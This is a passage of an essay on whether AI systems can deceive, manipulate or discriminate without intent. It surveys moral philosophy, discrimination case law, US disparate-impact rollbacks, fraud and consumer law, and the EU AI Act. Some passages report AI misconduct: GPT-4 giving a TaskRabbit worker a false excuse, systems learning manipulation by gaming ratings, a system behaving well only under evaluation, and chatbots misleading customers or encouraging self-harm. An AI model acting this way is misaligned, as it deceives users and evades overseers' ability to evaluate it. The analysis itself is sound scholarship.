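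Intention is also a basis for blame. A shop that tells its chatbot to lie about stock deserves more blame than one that does not know its chatbot is doing so, and a definition that covers both cases seems to treat them alike. Tarsney argues that a system's mental states might determine whether it is blameworthy, but that we can establish that its statements mislead people without settling that question. Keeping the two issues separate is easy in a regulation but harder in conversation, where "manipulative" is an accusation.

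A third reason for requiring intent is to protect legitimate speech. People often say false things in good faith, and if the law punished them whenever a listener was misled, a doctor might stop offering uncertain diagnoses. Strict liability could also restrict what chatbots say. Although a chatbot can't be frightened into silence, its developer might make it refuse all medical questions, which would be a loss to the people who ask them. However, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warn that the use of AI might escape liability for speech where that liability depends on intention.

 

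The best reason is that knowing a system's aims helps us predict its behavior. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a notion of intent could help to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives to manipulate. If customers stopped believing claims about low stock, the copying bot would keep making them, while the sales bot would look for another false claim that worked. A developer who knows which bot she has can therefore predict what it will do next. Her prediction depends little on whether the bots' internal states are really intentions, which Tarsney considers mostly a dispute between rival theories of mind. But the fact that aims are useful for prediction is no reason to wait until we find them before saying that a system has misled someone.

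Critics also object that effect-based definitions cover too much, since a broken calculator would count as deceiving and poverty as coercing. Supporters can narrow the definitions by requiring a pattern, an unjustified disadvantage or a departure from what people are entitled to, but the last two require moral judgements that measurement can't settle. How much the breadth matters depends on how the label is used. Covering honest mistakes is unacceptable if the label leads to a prison sentence, but covering a few too many cases does little harm if it only leads a developer to check a chatbot's answers. Shkolnikov takes a similar view of Park and colleagues' definition, which he considers useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining why a model misled someone.

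### Whether intention affects what is permissible

Many philosophers think that intention can determine whether an act is permissible, as well as being relevant to blame and prediction. The best-known principle of this kind is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In a standard example, one pilot bombs civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. Another bombs a military target, foreseeing that the same number of civilians will die. According to the doctrine, the second pilot may be acting permissibly but the first is not.

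The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version, on which someone may perform an act with a good and a bad effect only if:

- The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

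This doctrine gives the no-motive argument little support, even if intention does affect permissibility. Nobody intended the shop's customers to hold false beliefs, but that satisfies only the second condition. The third fails because the extra sales come through those false beliefs, and selling a few more products is hardly a serious enough reason to mislead people. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to minimise the harm they foresee, which the shop could do by connecting the chatbot to its stock records.

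Judith Jarvis Thomson and James Rachels rejected the doctrine of double effect because it makes the permissibility of an act depend on the character of the person doing it. Thomson imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to answer that it depends on what he would intend. He needs to know about the factory, the children and the war. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that this objection misunderstands how intention enters the doctrine, and reformulates the doctrine using the distinction between types of act and particular acts.

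The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the objection further in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguishes an act's permissibility from its "meaning", which is the significance of the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons they had. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the distinction with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only to get good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but his reasons reflect badly on him. Scanlon thinks blame responds to an act's meaning, so we can blame people for permissible acts.

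Scanlon allows that intentions sometimes affect permissibility indirectly. They can help us predict what a person will do next, and they matter when people rely on them. For example, if a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health in order to inherit her money, his intention matters because he is misleading her about it.

The argument that a system without a motive cannot deceive is awkward for defenders of companion chatbots. Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely user that it cares about her, and she confides in it for that reason. If it has no motives, it doesn't care about her, and what it told her is false. The lack of a motive is part of what makes the statement misleading, so it can't also be a defence.

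Scanlon's critics think that some acts are wrong because of the intention behind them. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, imagines someone who tells your friends an embarrassing truth about you just to humiliate you. The truth would have come out anyway, and there may be no lasting damage. Lillehammer argues that the aim of humiliating you is enough to explain why the act is wrong, and doesn't merely make it worse. Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, defends the doctrine of double effect against Scanlon. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon’s Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers Scanlon's framework a viable alternative to the doctrine.

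Lillehammer's example suggests that a machine without intentions can't commit every wrong that a person can. If a chatbot reveals the same embarrassing fact because it came up in a search, you may be upset, but nobody has set out to humiliate you. Discrimination is different, because much of its harm doesn't depend on the insult. Scanlon thinks the crucial feature of racial discrimination is that many people share the same attitudes, so members of a group lose access to important opportunities. Hiring software used by many employers can have the same result without having any attitude toward the applicants.

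It is less clear that a machine can act impermissibly. Lillehammer reports that Scanlon applies questions of permissibility only to alternatives that an agent can choose between, and a system that we can't blame may not choose in the relevant sense either. But we can still ask whether the people who run the system act permissibly. A shop manager can choose whether to keep using a chatbot that misleads customers, and she can't justify keeping it by pointing out that it doesn't intend harm.

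### Inferring a bad motive from a bad result

Someone who assumes that these harms always come with a motive can also make the opposite mistake of inferring a motive from the harm. Shkolnikov gives the example of a program that tosses two coins. The first decides whether it trades on inside information, and the second decides whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program will trade and not admit it, which looks like a cover-up even though the two tosses are independent.

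Language models can mislead researchers in similar ways. Suppose a user asks a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and to reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the model says its number was 7. We can replay the game with all randomness switched off until the final answer, so the model is in the same state each time. If it gives different numbers, it can't have chosen each of them at the start. Shkolnikov concludes that a model's later account of a choice doesn't show that it made the choice earlier, and the same applies to its account of its reasons.

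Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model will occasionally give a false answer even when it assigns a much higher probability to the true one. To find out whether a model tends to mislead, researchers have to look at the probabilities it gives to true and false answers, as well as the answer it produced.

Moral disapproval makes the mistake easier to make. The psychologist Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a runaway trolley. If someone diverts it to save five people and kills a worker, we tend to call his death a side effect. If someone does the same to save a rare wildflower, we may be tempted to say that they intended him to die, even though his death doesn't contribute to the rescue in either case.

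Leaving out the instructions that an AI system received can make it seem to have an aim of its own. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told how GPT-4 persuaded a TaskRabbit worker to solve a visual puzzle by claiming to have a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine points out that researchers had told the model to hire someone, and had given it an account and a false name. The story is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 developed an aim of its own. But a model can pursue an aim that someone else gave it, and for Shkolnikov that is enough for deceit if the system also intends to mislead. Whether or not GPT-4 intended to mislead the worker, the worker received a false explanation.

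## Discrimination law: treatment, grounds and effects

Courts had to deal with unintended harm long before algorithms were a concern. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Only a disparate treatment claim requires proof about the decision-maker's reasons.

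### Three American cases

Until 1965, a Duke Power plant in North Carolina kept its Black employees in the labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. On the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect, the company began requiring two aptitude tests, in addition to a high school diploma, for new hires in the other departments. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

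In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. White employees without diplomas were already doing the work well, so the company's diploma and test requirements did not measure ability to do the job. The Court held that good intent does not save a test that creates "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and is unrelated to the job.

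Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a specific practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

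The Constitution's ban on discrimination is narrower and covers only purposeful discrimination. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. In Washington v. Davis (1976), the Supreme Court held that such a disproportionate impact can be evidence of a discriminatory purpose but does not by itself violate the Constitution. The Court worried that a rule based on effects would put a range of tax, welfare and licensing laws in doubt.

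Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979) defined discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute preference for civil service jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney did well in the exams but kept losing jobs to veterans with lower scores. The legislators must have known that the preference would disadvantage women, but the Court held that a discriminatory purpose meant choosing the policy "because of" that effect, not merely "in spite of" it.

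This is the distinction between Bob's insurance money and Alice's car. Massachusetts would presumably have been happy to help veterans without excluding any women. The exclusion was a side effect, and under Feeney a side effect is not a purpose, even when it is certain to occur. An official who runs a hiring algorithm, sees that it rejects mostly women and keeps it for its accuracy is in the same position as the legislators.

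### Grounds without motives

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, by contrast, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, whatever the discriminator's motive. In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), the council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so he had to pay 75p and she swam free. The council only wanted to help people on low incomes, but the House of Lords still found direct sex discrimination because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

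EU law is similar. In Dekker (1990), an employer turned down a pregnant applicant because its insurer would not cover her maternity leave. The employer's reason was financial, but the European Court of Justice held that the refusal was direct discrimination because only women can be pregnant. It also held that the applicant did not have to prove fault.

Indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination generally cannot be justified this way, though in Britain direct age discrimination can. A company accused of using a biased algorithm would therefore rather face a claim of indirect discrimination, because it could then argue that the algorithm is accurate and useful.

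In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some algorithms discriminate directly, though most lawyers had assumed the charge would be indirect discrimination. An algorithm can discriminate directly by using a criterion that is inseparable from the protected trait, as pension age was from sex. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", is an example. It makes no difference whether a person or a training procedure picked the criterion. An algorithm can also discriminate directly by reproducing human prejudice. British courts already count a decision as direct discrimination if race influenced it unconsciously, so a model that learns from such decisions may discriminate in the same way.

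Their argument removes the need to show that the machine had a motive, but it probably covers a minority of cases, because most criteria that a model learns are only loosely related to race or sex. To prove that prejudice shaped the training data, a claimant also needs access to that data and to the people who produced it.

### Disrespect, harm and social meaning

These legal tests correspond roughly to philosophical views about why discrimination is wrong. One view is that it is disrespectful. Larry Alexander (1992) argued that the wrong lies in judging people to have less moral worth than they do. For Benjamin Eidelson (2015), failing to give a person's interests or autonomy their proper weight is enough. A hiring model doesn't judge anyone's moral worth, so only the people who build or use it could be guilty on Alexander's account, but an employer who never checks whom the model rejects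 may also be guilty on Eidelson's.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off. This view applies easily to machines, but it has trouble with discrimination that does no harm. Suppose a racist clerk refuses to let a passenger board a plane, and the plane crashes. The refusal leaves the passenger much better off, but the clerk still seems to have wronged him. A defender of the harm view can reply that such refusals usually harm people, or that being insulted is itself a harm, though the second reply partly relies on the disrespect view.

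Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that it treats them as moral inferiors. Seating pupils by surname demeans nobody, but seating Black pupils on one side of a school hall and white pupils on the other is demeaning because of the history of segregation. Neither the head teacher's intent nor whether any pupil was upset settles whether the seating is demeaning. On this account, a machine's output could demean people without anyone intending it, although it is harder to say what an unexplained score expresses than what a segregated hall expresses.

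Hellman later added a duty to avoid compounding injustice, a principle that suits algorithms better. If people are poor credit risks because others cheated them out of their savings, a lender that rejects them as poor risks compounds that injustice, even if its forecast is accurate.

### A hiring model that never sees race

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. The employer's model receives applicants' postcodes but not their race. It selects 80% of applicants from the north of the city and 30% of those from the south.

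| | Northern applicants | Selected | Southern applicants | Selected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 48 | 40 | 12 | 60 |
| Group B | 20 | 16 | 80 | 24 | 40 |

The model selects the two groups at the same rate within each half of the city. The overall gap arises because most members of group B live in the south. Postcode is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a trait that is not among the model's inputs.

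US agencies have long compared selection rates with the four-fifths rule, from guidelines they issued in 1978. A group's selection rate is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is

0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

which is below 0.80. To reach the threshold, the model would have had to select 48 people from group B.

The rule is only a rule of thumb, partly because the ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. If the employer had selected six out of ten from group A and four out of ten from group B, the ratio would be the same, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time between two groups with equal prospects. With 100 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, it would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The ratio can also be high when rejection rates differ greatly. If an employer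 accepts 99% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.91, well above the rule's threshold, although the employer rejects the second group ten times as often.

Deleting the postcode might not help much, because the applicant's school, previous employer or sports club may reveal much the same thing. A proxy can also be useful for legitimate reasons. Perhaps people in the south have a long journey to work and tend to leave within a year. Or perhaps the model learned from the ratings of managers who disliked group B, so that a southern postcode predicts the managers' prejudice instead of the applicant's performance. The model could select the same people in both cases, and also if a manager had asked the developer to include postcodes to keep group B out.

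| Test | Does the model discriminate? |
|---|---|
| Disparate treatment under Title VII | Only if someone used postcodes because of what they reveal about race |
| Disparate impact under Title VII | Yes, unless the employer can justify using postcodes and there is no suitable alternative with less impact |
| US Constitution, for a public employer | Only if the employer used postcodes because of their effect on group B |
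| British direct discrimination | Probably not, unless prejudice shaped the ratings or the choice of postcodes |
| British indirect discrimination | Yes, unless using postcodes is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim |
| Disrespect | Only if the people responsible gave group B's interests or worth too little weight |
| Harm | Yes, if it leaves members of group B worse off than they should be |
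| Social meaning | Only if rejecting people by postcode demeans group B in that society |

Using postcodes is unlikely by itself to be direct discrimination, because a third of the southern applicants belong to group A and the match with race is therefore too loose. If the employer justifies using postcodes by pointing to long journeys, it could instead ask applicants how they would travel to work, which might predict resignations better and exclude fewer people. It could not raise group B's scores, because Title VII prohibits adjusting test scores by race.

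### The American shift towards intent

The federal government has been abandoning the disparate-impact test. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Under the order, agencies must also give enforcement a low priority, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

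The first major rule concerned Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025), in force since 10 December 2025, deleted a ban on methods of running a program that "have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination". The department also cut the words "or effect" from "purpose or effect" in a provision about where to locate facilities, and removed a paragraph on affirmative action.

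The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in April and June. The Labor Department's version took effect on 2 July (National Law Review, *Title VI Shift*, 2026), and the Education Department made a similar change for schools later that month (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced its own rule on 23 July. Its civil rights director said that the department would not press hospitals and universities to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". Researchers have found that at least one widely used system for deciding which patients get extra care favours white patients. If a hospital uses such software, HHS now has to show that the discrimination was intentional to enforce Title VI.

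Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to include an "effects test" much like the one in Griggs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, replaced it with a statement that the act contains no such test. Neutral criteria now break the rule only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. This is the change that matters most for algorithms, because lenders have used automated scoring for decades.

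If our hiring model were used for lending instead, the new rule would make the lender liable when a manager had picked postcodes to keep out group B, but not when the model had learned the same pattern by itself, even though the same people would be refused loans.

The official commentary on the old regulation stated that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment, but warned that neutral factors could still fail the effects test. The CFPB kept the first statement, which is reasonable since our model does treat people with the same postcode alike, but deleted the warning. Without the warning, the no-motive argument becomes a fairly good legal defence, because the model has no motive, the lender did not choose the proxy, and the size of the gap no longer matters by itself.

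The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, arguing that they exceeded its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Section 552.056 of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The act also uses an intent test for manipulation. Section 552.056 does not apply to insurers already subject to rules on unfair discrimination, and federally insured banks comply with it if they follow banking law. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000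 for one that can't.

When the Texas attorney general investigates a complaint, he can ask a company for high-level descriptions of a system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, and for the metrics the company uses to evaluate its performance. The act does not list results broken down by group, though he can ask for other documents he reasonably needs. Without those results, it would be hard even to notice the gap in our example.

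Colorado's 2024 AI act, by contrast, defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differential impact as well as treatment. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination. The state postponed the act until the end of June 2026, then repealed this duty that May, before it took effect.

### The reasons and the objections

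The legal case for the shift rests mainly on the wording of the statutes. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the Supreme Court said that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. It assumed, without deciding, that agencies' regulations could also prohibit discriminatory effects, but it stopped private plaintiffs from enforcing those regulations. The Justice Department says that its own enforcement has been "minimal and sporadic" since then. The rule's immediate effect may therefore be modest, although only the agencies could still enforce the effects test after Sandoval.

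The CFPB argues that Congress signals disparate-impact liability with words about effects. Title VII prohibits practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits making housing "otherwise unavailable", but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a trait. Opponents reply that a 1976 Senate report said courts were free to consider effects, and that in Inclusive Communities (2015) the Supreme Court found disparate-impact liability in a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no such wording. The CFPB answers that a nearby exemption for property appraisers would have been pointless if that section didn't cover disparate impact. This is a serious argument about what Congress enacted, but it is no reason to think that people whom an algorithm wrongly turns away have suffered less.

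A second argument is that liability for effects causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. An employer who fears a lawsuit over our model could select eight more people from group B just to reach the four-fifths threshold. The Justice Department thinks this pressure towards racial balancing raises serious constitutional problems. Some commenters on the CFPB's proposal, which received roughly 64,500 comments, objected that the bureau had given no examples of lenders doing this and that lenders, unlike employers with one vacancy, don't have to refuse one person to accept another.

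The objection is right about quotas, but the question is harder if the employer compares several equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap. Nobody's score depends on their race, but the employer has chosen the model because of its effect on racial groups, which closely resembles Feeney's definition of a purpose. Supporters of disparate-impact law can reply that removing an unnecessary obstacle doesn't disadvantage anyone because of race. Critics such as Justice Antonin Scalia objected to making decisions because of their racial outcomes. Courts may have to settle the question, since developers also reduce bias in practice by choosing models this way.

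The CFPB also suggests that liability for effects burdens AI developers and lenders, and could stop them from using models that would extend credit to more people. That could happen, though the bureau doesn't estimate how much credit would be lost. The same liability can also lead lenders to find good borrowers whom a crude model missed. In any case, the bureau says that policy can't override the law.

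Many opponents objected that intent is hardest to prove when an algorithm makes the decision. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, makes a similar point about hiring in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. An employer who can't explain a decision can hardly have made it because of race, so an intent test is most lenient towards the systems that people understand least. NHeLP, a health law group, calls the result "a profound enforcement gap".

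In response to the argument that looking at effects helps to uncover hidden intent, the Justice Department said that investigators can still use disparities as evidence, and HHS intends to do so. Disparities are better evidence of intent when people make the decisions than when models do. If a manager rejects most of group B and can't give a good reason, we may suspect prejudice, but if a model does so, the obvious explanation is a correlation in the data, and the disparity is weak evidence of what anyone intended. The department's position is also in tension with the attorney general's advice of July 2025, which, as Pillsbury's *U.S. DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes, recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

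### What remains

Agencies can't repeal a statute, so individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. The applicants suing Workday are relying on this. But in a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that the law reaches only practices reflecting "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Under that reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and our employer's worry about long journeys would easily meet that standard.

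This would turn an effect-based test into a method of detecting probable intent. That is hard to reconcile with Griggs, in which the Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding any intent. Courts do not have to follow the office's opinion. In October, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, though employers and courts could still calculate the ratio without them. A disparate-impact case on its way to the Supreme Court could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

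Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026. They argue that the rule is arbitrary and contrary to the credit act. They also argue that the acting director's appointment makes it invalid in any case, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on 29 October. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), thinks it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

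State laws that recognise disparate impact, prominently New Jersey's, still apply, although the executive order asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides them. The Fair Housing Act also still covers home loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the credit rule will therefore matter most for products such as credit cards, personal loans and car loans. In a state with no disparate-impact law, a bank that used postcodes to score applications for both mortgages and car loans might have to justify the resulting racial gap in mortgages but not in car loans.

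## Law on deception, manipulation and threats

As in discrimination law, some rules on deception and threats depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, and others depend on the conduct's likely effect on people. For example, if a shop's chatbot falsely says "only two left" and nobody at the shop knows, the shop has probably not committed fraud, but it may well have broken consumer law.

### Rules that require a state of mind

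In the 1880s, the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The company still needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors took for granted. The Board mostly refused, and the company collapsed. In Derry v Peek (1889), the House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud, because they honestly believed what they had written. A false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true.

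Recklessness is enough for fraud, so the law covers Frankfurt's bullshitter, provided he wants people to act on what he says. Lord Herschell added that once a claimant has proved fraud, "the motive of the person guilty of it is immaterial". The no-motive argument, taken literally, therefore fails even under the rule that looks most favourable to it.

The fraud rule protects people who make honest mistakes, at the expense of those who believe them. Parliament soon decided this was too generous to company directors, and in 1890 it made them liable for false statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing the statements were true.

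US defamation law requires a state of mind in order to protect public debate. Since New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) and the cases that extended it, public officials and public figures have had to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term doesn't refer to ill will, so a newspaper that hates a senator isn't liable for an honest error about him. Private individuals can usually win by proving negligence.

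English law defines blackmail by what the person making the threat wants and believes. Under the Theft Act 1968, blackmail is an unwarranted demand with menaces, made in order to gain something or cause someone a loss. A demand is warranted if the person making it believes that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to back it up. A creditor can therefore threaten to sue without committing blackmail. The definition also means that nobody blackmailed Ines when the payment system froze her account until she dropped her dispute, because nobody at the company knew about the demand.

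### Rules about likely effects

EU consumer law protects consumers' decisions and honest sellers who would lose business to dishonest ones. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids sellers from giving false information, such as about a product's availability, if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) explains that authorities do not have to prove that anyone's behaviour actually changed. Even accurate information can be misleading if the seller presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

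A seller can break EU consumer law even after taking every reasonable precaution. Team4 Travel sold Austrian skiing holidays to British schools, and its brochure described certain hotels as exclusive to it on certain dates. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts but let a competitor book rooms anyway. In CHS Tour Services v Team4 Travel (2013), the European Court of Justice held that such a claim can be misleading even if the agency has shown all the care expected of it. A shop is in much the same position if its chatbot relies on an out-of-date stock list and wrongly tells a customer that an item is nearly sold out. The customer hurries to buy, even though most philosophers would call the chatbot's claim a mistake rather than deception.

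In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC can get an order against the practice without proving intent. But if the company has not broken a specific FTC rule, the agency can win refunds for customers only by showing that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

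The EU directive also prohibits aggressive practices, and this prohibition would cover a case like Ines's. Authorities have to consider whether the company used harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way likely to impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. One factor is whether it put up "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to customers exercising their contractual rights. Effect-based definitions of coercion are weak mainly because they lack a baseline, and here what the contract entitles Ines to provides one. A routine passport check would probably be allowed because it is not disproportionate.

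### "Purposefully" in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act deals specifically with manipulation and deception by AI systems. A company may not market, supply or use a system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
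- People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes them or others significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have meant to manipulate people, but "or the effect" suggests that the ban can apply even if no one meant to distort their behaviour. A company's lawyer could argue that a machine has no purposes and so does nothing purposefully. On that reading, the ban would cover unintended effects only when a human had chosen the technique.

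The Commission rejects that reading. It applies "purposefully" to the technique, not to anyone's state of mind, so a technique qualifies if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to. It also lists deceptive techniques separately from purposefully manipulative ones, so on its reading "purposefully" does not apply to deception. It defines deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people.

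The Commission also reads the word "objective" broadly. The objective of distorting behaviour may be the provider's, the deployer's, or an implicit objective of the system itself. If there is no such objective, the effect is enough. The Commission calls the company's intent "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition".

The ban therefore extends to manipulation that no human intended. The Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues among others, accepts that a system may learn to manipulate by imitating its training data, by gaming human ratings, or because deception improves its performance on its task. One of its examples is a system that behaves well only during evaluation, which might fall under the ban if significant harm was reasonably likely.

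The odd idea that a technique can "objectively" aim at something when nobody aims at it makes most sense as a function-based definition. On this reading, a technique is purposefully manipulative when it persists because it manipulates people. The Commission doesn't put it this way, but its examples fit this definition. A line that a chatbot merely copied would then not be purposefully manipulative, though it might still be deceptive.

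Recital 29, in the Council of the EU's published text, partly supports this reading by stating that the provider or deployer need not intend to cause significant harm. The support is limited, because a company can intend to manipulate people without intending to harm them. The recital also says that authorities may be unable to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the company could not control. That suggests they can sometimes assume such an intention when the cause lies within the system.

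### Accidents and hallucinations

The Commission makes two allowances for unintended behaviour. A system whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" is not using purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions wherever significant harm is reasonably likely. A system that hallucinates, meaning that it generates false information without its developers intending this, may not count as using deceptive techniques. This applies particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive purposes such as health, education or elections.

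Both allowances combine the reason a system produces a false statement with the provider's carelessness, though we could treat these separately. Whether the statement is incidental depends on why the system produces it, and a provider's carelessness doesn't make an accident purposeful. The combination is still reasonable as a practical rule. It effectively holds companies responsible for unintended manipulation when they could have foreseen serious harm and did too little to prevent it.

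The Commission illustrates this with a well-being chatbot. The provider wants it to support a healthy lifestyle, but it exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies, even though nobody intended the harm, if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and took no proper precautions. It would not apply to harm caused by events in a user's personal life that the provider could not have known about.

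The requirement of significant harm excludes far more cases than "purposefully" does. The Commission counts the number of people affected when it assesses significance, but it also wants the effect on each individual to be significant. If a million customers each lost a few euros by buying a kettle too quickly, the case would probably still fall outside the ban, leaving it to consumer law. The Commission prefers a narrow interpretation because the fines are so high, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

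The prohibition took effect in February 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and deception first among the practices the act bans. The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. If a court read "purposefully" as requiring a human purpose, the ban would cover much less.

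The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and added to its list of banned practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One addition, which has applied since 2 December, covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) doesn't mention purpose, technique or effect on behaviour. The rule is act-based, so an investigator can apply it by checking what the system generates and whether there was consent.

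### The Texas alternative

Texas has a much shorter rule. Section 552.052 of its AI act prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Only a person can break this rule, so the natural reading is that the developer or deployer must have the aim. A company would not have broken it if its companion chatbot learned to encourage self-harm because distressed users talked for longer, unless perhaps the company found out and kept the chatbot running for that reason.

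The Texas rule is broader than the European one in that it requires neither a special technique nor harm. A developer who builds a chatbot to encourage suicide breaks it even if every user ignores the advice. The rule's emphasis on intent may partly reflect American free-speech law, which protects most speech that isn't intended to incite crime. The act also forbids officials from interpreting it in a way that restricts free speech.

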